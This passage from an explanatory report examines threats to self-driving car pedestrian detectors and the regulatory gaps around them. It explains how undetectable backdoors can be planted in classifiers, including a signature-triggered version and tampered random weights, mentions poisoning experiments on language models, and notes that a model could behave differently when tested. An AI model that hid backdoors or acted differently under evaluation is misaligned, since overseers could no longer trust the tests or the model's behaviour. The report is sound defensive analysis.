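Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this can reduce its accuracy. One classifier in the last row of the table was trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel's brightness. It labelled 85% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and stable for 60%. A classifier of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 labelled 58% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35%. The test images were small photographs of single objects, and 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness range.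 A printed patch can change a pixel's brightness by much more.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The second-place program had no recorded errors, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

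Verification programs sometimes disagree, and it can be hard to tell which is right. One program reported proofs of all 200 claims about a pair of image networks, while the winner proved 123. The designers of that test had removed cases with known counterexamples, so the scores don't show whether the 200 proofs were correct. For an adaptive cruise control network, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 34 of 50 claims and two other programs reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one claim was reported as both proved and disproved. Ladner and colleagues did not penalise any of the three programs, probably because the rules tolerate small rounding differences. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds its numbers.

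### Backdoors that no feasible inspection can find

A carmaker that can't prove a model safe may also find it impossible to detect a backdoor by inspecting the model, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. With a secret key, the company can slightly alter any input to get the output it wants. The researchers' proofs depend on how much the customer can see.

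| | Customer can only submit inputs | Customer also sees the parameters and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are infeasible to solve |
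| Who can use the backdoor | Only someone with the key | Anyone who has seen one input before and after the change |

The result for any classifier relies on digital signatures, which also protect software updates. The model treats part of its input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $s$:

$$\tilde{f}(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's output} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ f(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

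Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so the customer will never find an input on which $\tilde{f}$ and the honest model $f$ differ, no matter how many images they test. But a customer who examined the parameters might notice the signature check, because the researchers did not try to hide it.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the parameters is harder. One of the two constructions uses a network that computes

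$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest company draws the numbers $g_i$ at random and then trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest company draws $g_i$ so that adding the secret key to $x$ shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each term, and therefore the model's answer. The altered $g_i$ look random to anyone who can't solve the lattice problem, whose difficulty some modern encryption also relies on. The dishonest company can use the correct data and training program, because it tampers only with the random numbers.

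Both results have limits that should make them less worrying to a carmaker. The second doesn't cover driving models, because they have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave other training methods as an open question. The first result applies to large classifiers, but using the backdoor requires fine control of the input. Someone standing beside the road can't set a camera's pixels precisely enough to form a signature, although the researchers suggest that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor less fragile. The backdoor would be more useful to an attacker who already had access to the car's software.

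Undetectable backdoors also limit what verification can achieve. In a backdoored network of the second kind, every input has a nearby altered version that changes the answer, so a correct verifier can never prove the network robust to changes of that size. If a fast verifier could often prove robustness for networks of the same kind without a backdoor, anyone could use it to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which contradicts the theorem. A fast verifier would therefore almost always fail to prove robustness for these networks, even when the developer was honest, though any proof it did produce would be valid.

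Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect, but might not know why.

An attacker who can only supply mislabelled training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if such data can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training. Experiments with four language models supported this. But the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and a carmaker that doesn't suspect that a yellow helmet is the trigger has no such examples. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes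 that the attacker influences training only through the labels, so it doesn't cover poisoned examples whose labels are all correct.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without looking for germs, and introduces methods that work even on undetectable backdoors. To get the answer for a particular input, these methods run the model on random inputs and calculate the answer from the outputs, without ever running the model directly on the original input.

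Suppose the correct answer is a linear function, so that $f(x) = f(x - r) + f(r)$ for any $r$. A backdoored model $\tilde{f}$ is right for 99% of ordinary inputs but wrong for one that the attacker has chosen. The defender picks a random $r$ and computes

$$\tilde{f}(x - r) + \tilde{f}(r)$$

If $r$ and $x - r$ both look like ordinary inputs, each answer is wrong at most 1% of the time, so the sum is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the median makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who can corrupt the answer for $x$ still can't corrupt the answers for most random inputs without ruining the model's accuracy.

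The proofs require the correct answers to follow a known type of pattern, at least approximately. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. Pedestrian recognition has no known pattern of this kind. Subtracting one street photograph from another doesn't produce a third, and nobody knows how to calculate whether a woman is in one picture from the answers for two unrelated ones. The method therefore can't clean a pedestrian detector unless someone finds a similar relationship between images.

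Adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's outputs seems more practical. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers it. According to the 2024 paper, however, a dishonest trainer can corrupt the outputs for all the inputs near a chosen one, so that their average is wrong too. Noise strong enough to hide a yellow helmet would also make the rest of the picture useless.

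### What road testing can show

Enough road testing gives evidence about the whole system without requiring a definition of a pedestrian. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated the distance needed. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

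If the true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in $n$ miles is about $e^{-\lambda n}$. The test is long enough when a fleet at the benchmark rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. If one person died during the test, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same comparison would require fewer than four million injury-free miles.

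RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that, with numbers like these, nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are already on the road. Distance is less of an obstacle than it was, since Waymo reported more than 200 million autonomous miles in 2026, but those miles involved many versions of the software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. He adds that the death rate for human drivers varies widely with conditions, which makes a fair benchmark hard to choose.

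Mileage is much weaker evidence against a deliberate attack, because road tests, like accuracy tests, can miss a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one scene in a million, a test of 100,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a tester would need about three million scenes for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

The mileage calculation also assumes that future miles will resemble the test miles, which an attacker can prevent. Suppose a backdoor would cause one death per 10 billion miles of ordinary traffic. The chance of a death from it during a 275-million-mile test is less than 3%. After the test, the attacker could make the trigger common by handing out the hat or bag that activates the backdoor. If the trigger is an object that doesn't exist yet, no amount of test driving will reveal the backdoor.

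An average can also hide who is being harmed. A fleet with ten deaths in two billion miles would have less than half the benchmark rate, even if all ten victims were delivery riders in yellow helmets. An investigator would have to compare the victims to notice the pattern.

### An independent braking monitor

Engineers can prove much more if the claim doesn't mention people. A separate braking monitor could follow this rule for any solid object:

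$$\text{brake if } d \le v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path, $v$ the car's speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act, and $a$ the braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the monitor has to act when the object is 18 metres away. The program is short, and an engineer could prove that it gives the right command for every distance and speed. A backdoor in the main model wouldn't affect that proof, whatever its trigger.

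The proof covers the command, but to protect a pedestrian, the monitor also needs a sensor that detects her and doesn't fail for the same reasons as the main sensors. The main computer must not be able to switch the monitor off, as Uber's did in Tempe. If the monitor uses its own trained model, the developer also has to train it on different data, or the same poisoned examples could plant the backdoor in both models.

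The brakes must also perform as assumed in the formula. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs about 28 metres to stop. If the monitor started braking only at 18 metres, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. Always assuming a wet road would be safer for the pedestrian but would cause more unnecessary braking.

Even a perfect monitor can't stop the car in time if someone steps out closer than its stopping distance. A tampered planner could also swerve into a person on the pavement before the car could stop, because that person would enter the car's path only when it turned. Braking alone can't guarantee that the car won't hit people, so its steering and acceleration also need limits.

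### Limits on planned motion

A limiter between the planner and the controls could reject any command that exceeds a fixed speed, acceleration or steering rate. Under the same assumptions as before, a car limited to 30 km/h can stop in about 7.5 metres, compared with 18 metres at 50 km/h. An acceleration limit would also weaken the backdoor in which a balloon made a model recommend sudden acceleration. With a limit of 2 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h could reach only about 37 km/h after one second.

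It is fairly easy to prove that a car will never exceed a speed limit if the limiter is simple and nothing can bypass it. If the limit depends on the type of street, the guarantee holds even when the model fails to recognise a pedestrian. A rule such as "slow down near people" would depend on the same recognition that an attacker might have corrupted. A street-based limit still requires the car to know which street it is on, so an attacker who changed its map or position estimate could raise the limit. The limiter's software also needs protection, and signed updates help only if the person signing them is honest.

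Limits on how a car can move reduce harm but don't rule it out. A car obeying a 30 km/h limit can still hit someone at 30 km/h. Very strict limits would make the car safer but slow it down in ordinary traffic, and they could prevent it from swerving or accelerating when it needs to avoid a collision.

Verifiers can already prove stronger claims about motion in small systems. The 2026 competition included 12 networks for simple control tasks, each with two to six variables such as position and speed. The claim was that every state the network classifies as safe meets the safety rules and leads only to other states classified as safe. If this is true and the system starts in one of these states, it stays safe at every later step. The best programs proved the claim for six networks and disproved it for the other six.

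This is closer to what a car would need, because it covers every state within set bounds rather than only small changes to a few images. But the proof relies on equations that predict how the system moves. For a car in traffic, those equations would have to include how fast a pedestrian can move or change direction. If the proof assumed that nobody moves faster than 2 metres a second, it would not cover a running child. The system would also need an accurate position for each pedestrian, so the proof would still depend on detecting them.

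### Records of data and training

A manufacturer can also record which data, program and settings produced a model, and store a digital fingerprint of each. If someone later replaces the training data, its fingerprint will no longer match. Researchers have developed methods that let a company prove it ran a given training program correctly, without the customer having to repeat the training.

Such a proof shows where a model came from, but the model can still have a backdoor if the data contained poisoned examples from the start. Somebody has to check the data, but a person looking at street images has no reason to suspect a yellow helmet. The records also have to be complete, which is hard to guarantee if the insider who altered the data also keeps them.

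The random numbers need protection too, since the dishonest company had to alter only those in the network made of cosines. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to protect them. The customer can supply the numbers, the company can prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers can generate them together, provided at least one server is honest. Proving that the training was correct takes the company considerably more work than the training itself, which would be a serious burden for a large driving model. These methods suit a customer who chooses the training program and only rents computing power. They are much less useful to a carmaker that lacks the expertise to design a model and buys a finished one, since the supplier then chooses the program as well.

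## Rules and standards for vehicle software and AI

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union or Japan, it must show an approval authority how it protects the car from cyberattacks. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. As of late 2026, neither system includes a specific test of whether a printed pattern or a backdoor can make a car miss a pedestrian. The EU's AI Act names both kinds of attack, but its requirements don't apply directly to cars.

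### Training the detector

Three voluntary international standards are relevant when a carmaker buys a pedestrian detector from a supplier that trains it on street images labelled by a contractor. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to find and treat cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that have not broken down, either because their design can't cope with a situation or because someone misuses them in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in vehicles, including how developers choose and check training data. It treats robustness as a consideration but sets no pass mark for any particular attack.

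Adversarial clothing is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. If a detector misses someone in reflective strips, the cause may be a design limitation, which ISO 21448 covers. Deliberate attacks fall outside that standard and are left to security engineers, who mostly protect computers and networks from intruders. But someone who designs a shirt to fool the detector exploits a design limitation without breaking into anything. In a company with separate safety and security teams, each could easily assume that the other was handling such attacks.

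### Cybersecurity approval

The carmaker's first binding duties come from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text of a cybersecurity regulation written under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU has required compliance for all new cars since July 2024. The carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. It must manage risks from suppliers, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protections.

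The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the carmaker rated as high in its assessment. It may therefore never test a risk that the carmaker left out or rated low. However, the authority must refuse approval if the carmaker leaves out threats listed in an annex. The table matches some of the attacks in earlier sections with the closest entries in that annex.

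| Attack | Closest threat in the annex | Listed response |
|---|---|---|
| Laser aimed at a lidar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Tampering with a sensor | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Backdoored model from a supplier | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Follow best practice in development |
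| Malicious update signed with a stolen key | Compromise of the software provider's keys | Security controls for storing keys |
| Adversarial shirt or roadside patch | No clear match | None |

Some of the responses listed in the annex would do little against the attacks they are paired with. For example, controls on remote access don't stop a laser. For falsified driving data, such as speed or mileage, the annex suggests comparing different sources of information, which resembles sensor fusion. The annex mentions backdoors only as a way into a company's servers, and it doesn't mention training data.

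The carmaker also has to consider "any other relevant risk", which can be read to include or exclude adversarial patches. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so a carmaker could argue that a patch on a shirt is excluded because it doesn't touch any of them. An authority could respond that a camera is an electronic component and that the annex already includes interference with sensors.

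After approval, the carmaker must monitor its vehicles for attacks, keep data that would help investigators, and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also deal with vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the rules don't specify a number of days. An attack that successfully hides a pedestrian might never appear in the yearly report, because it can look like an ordinary missed detection.

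### Approval of the driving system

A car that drives itself will need approval for that too. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries outside that arrangement, including the United States, China and Canada.

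Neither set of rules binds carmakers yet in late 2026. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries using the global regulation must put it into their own law before they can enforce it, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Meanwhile, the EU can approve driverless vehicles in small numbers under its own 2022 regulation. The text on EUR-Lex covers the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios to consider, and how authorities should judge simulation results.

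Under the UN rules, the carmaker will have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It will also have to pass an audit of its safety management, monitor its cars in use, and fit a recorder for safety data. The draft rules require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but they set no numerical performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

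This means the carmaker must argue that the car will respond to pedestrians safely enough wherever it is allowed to drive. It is less clear whether the argument must cover deliberate attempts to hide a pedestrian from the detector. AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules as consistent with the existing UN regulations on cybersecurity and updates. Proposed guidance on reporting cybersecurity problems focuses on threats to safety-relevant control units, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A shirt printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from the detector doesn't compromise a control unit, although a collision it caused could still be reportable as a safety event.

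Regulators are already discussing changes. A British paper from September 2026 identifies some requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provisions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the UN documents. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

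### Sending out a new version

Carmakers may want to update a pedestrian detector after a vehicle is approved, for example when the supplier retrains it on new images. UN Regulation 156 requires them to have an approved process for updates, protect the updates' authenticity and integrity, and keep records of software versions. They must also work out whether an update affects anything the authority has approved and, if it does, tell the authority. Regulation 155 similarly requires them to report changes that affect cybersecurity, and the authority can then accept the change or require more tests.

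Both regulations are "audit based", according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the VCA, the British approval authority. The authority's staff examine the carmaker's management systems and interview people involved. An audit can show whether the carmaker controls who signs an update, but it's unlikely to show whether someone has poisoned the new training images.

### Why the EU AI Act does not apply directly

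The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained models and adversarial examples. These requirements do not cover pedestrian detectors in vehicles subject to type-approval law, because the Act exempts those vehicles from most of its provisions on the grounds that they already have their own approval system.

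The European Commission must take the EU AI Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until it adopts such rules, a carmaker can sell a pedestrian detector without showing that the detector meets the Act's requirements on poisoning and adversarial examples.

### Self-certification in the United States

If the carmaker sold the same car in the United States, no federal authority would approve the detector or its update beforehand. The company would certify that the vehicle met the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which include no general cybersecurity standard and no standard for a complete automated driving system. NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, could investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it did with the Jeep. A company can therefore fix a dangerous fault without waiting for permission, but it can also release an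 update that introduces one.

NHTSA is reviewing how its existing rules fit automated vehicles. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research on how 81 safety standards apply to unusual vehicle designs. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the guidance, including safety management, safety cases and advanced testing methods. None is specifically about cybersecurity or attacks on AI, though the testing chapter could include them.

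Companies must report certain crashes involving automated and driver-assistance systems. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew and streamline these requirements. The reports could help investigators notice a pattern of similar crashes, but only after people have been hurt.

The United States voted for the global regulation on automated driving, but the vote doesn't make it American law. Under the 1998 agreement, the government is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline if it gives written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

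### The ban on Chinese and Russian software

In the United States, whether a pedestrian detector can be used in a new passenger vehicle would depend more on the supplier's nationality than on any test of the detector. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule banning the sale of new passenger vehicles with certain software from companies linked to China or Russia. The rule applies to software for automated driving and external communications from model year 2027, and to communications hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers must check their supply chains and declare compliance.

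The department's main reasons were that the Chinese or Russian government could force a company to hand over sensitive data or allow remote access to vehicles. Because backdoors are so hard to find, it makes some sense to refuse models from suppliers that a hostile government can control.

But checking a supplier's origin is a poor substitute for testing its software. An American supplier could have a dishonest employee or unknowingly use poisoned data, and the rule doesn't require a test for either. It also exempts software developed before 17 March 2026, provided no covered company maintains or changes it afterwards, so a backdoor already in that software could remain. The ban on automated driving software doesn't cover systems that only assist a driver, even if they use the same kind of pedestrian detector.

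Carmakers' trade associations objected mainly to the deadlines, because replacing and testing a component can take years. The Chinese government called the restrictions discriminatory.

### China and Japan

In China, where several companies run driverless taxis, mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates have applied to new models since January 2026. The cybersecurity standard is more concrete than Regulation 155 because it includes test methods, but the tests focus on the car's connections, communications, updates and data. China also plans its own regulation on automated driving. China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the regulation would follow the global draft but include more detailed provisions.

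Japan has allowed driverless services with a permit since 2023 and applies the UN cybersecurity regulation. In October 2026, it proposed that the UN group consider specific requirements for end-to-end models, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan's concerns included that these models' decisions are largely opaque and that the cause of a crash can be hard to find.

The table compares the main rules as they stand in late 2026.

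| Rule or standard | Is it binding? | Evidence from the manufacturer | Adversarial inputs or backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Management certificate, risk assessment, test results, yearly reports | Names sensor interference, but backdoors only in servers |
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Approved update process and version records | Names neither |
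| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted, but not yet in force for manufacturers | Safety case, audit, tests and monitoring | No fixed attack test |
| The three ISO standards | No, unless a contract or law requires them | Risk analysis, safety arguments and test records | No required attack test |
| EU AI Act | Not directly for type-approved vehicles | None directly for the driving system | Names both adversarial examples and poisoning |
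| US safety standards | Yes | The manufacturer's own certification | No general requirement for either |
| US Commerce Department rule | Yes | Declarations about suppliers | Aims to prevent malicious access, without testing models |
| Chinese cybersecurity standard | Yes, for new models | Management system and set tests | Tests focus on conventional vehicle security |

### Should attack tests be compulsory?

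One reason to make tests compulsory is that manufacturers control the evidence. A company has little reason to look for a weakness that would be expensive to fix and that the rules don't cover, and good results on ordinary images can hide it. Tests by outsiders can reveal large differences between cars, as the IIHS tests with reflective clothing did. An authority could run similar tests with printed patterns, sensor interference and misleading signs, and repeat them after major updates.

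A fixed test would be much less useful, because manufacturers could train for it. When Wu and colleagues trained a detector on patched stop signs, it became much more resistant to those patches but barely more resistant to patches on people. A test that used only stop signs would have made the detector look far safer. A fixed set of patterns would also go out of date, as the 2019 patches did against newer detectors.

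A dishonest manufacturer could make its software behave differently during a test. Volkswagen did this with diesel emissions, using software that recognised laboratory conditions and reduced pollution only then. A driving model could also learn to recognise an official test track and behave differently there, even if nobody intended it.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers would need an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests and repeated approval of every model update. This would be more flexible and could bring training data into the audit. But a company can follow a well-documented process and still produce a detector that a simple adversarial patch defeats.

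Authorities could avoid some of these problems by choosing attacks at random from a collection they keep secret and regularly change. Suppose a detector fails against 20% of the patterns in the collection. Its chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. With ten published patterns, the manufacturer could keep training until the detector passed them all, whatever happened with the others. Even the secret test measures only the attacks in the collection, and a real attacker may design a new one.

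Testers should therefore also design attacks for the particular model and its defences. This works best when they have access to the model's internals. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to give authorities enough confidential information to carry out their checks, and lets authorities test vehicles. An authority could probably begin such tests without a new regulation, provided it treated adversarial patches as a cybersecurity risk.

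These tests would need to be at the system level, with all the car's sensors working. They would still be a poor way to find a backdoor, since testers would have to guess the trigger. For backdoors, authorities would need to examine where the training data and models came from and who could change them.
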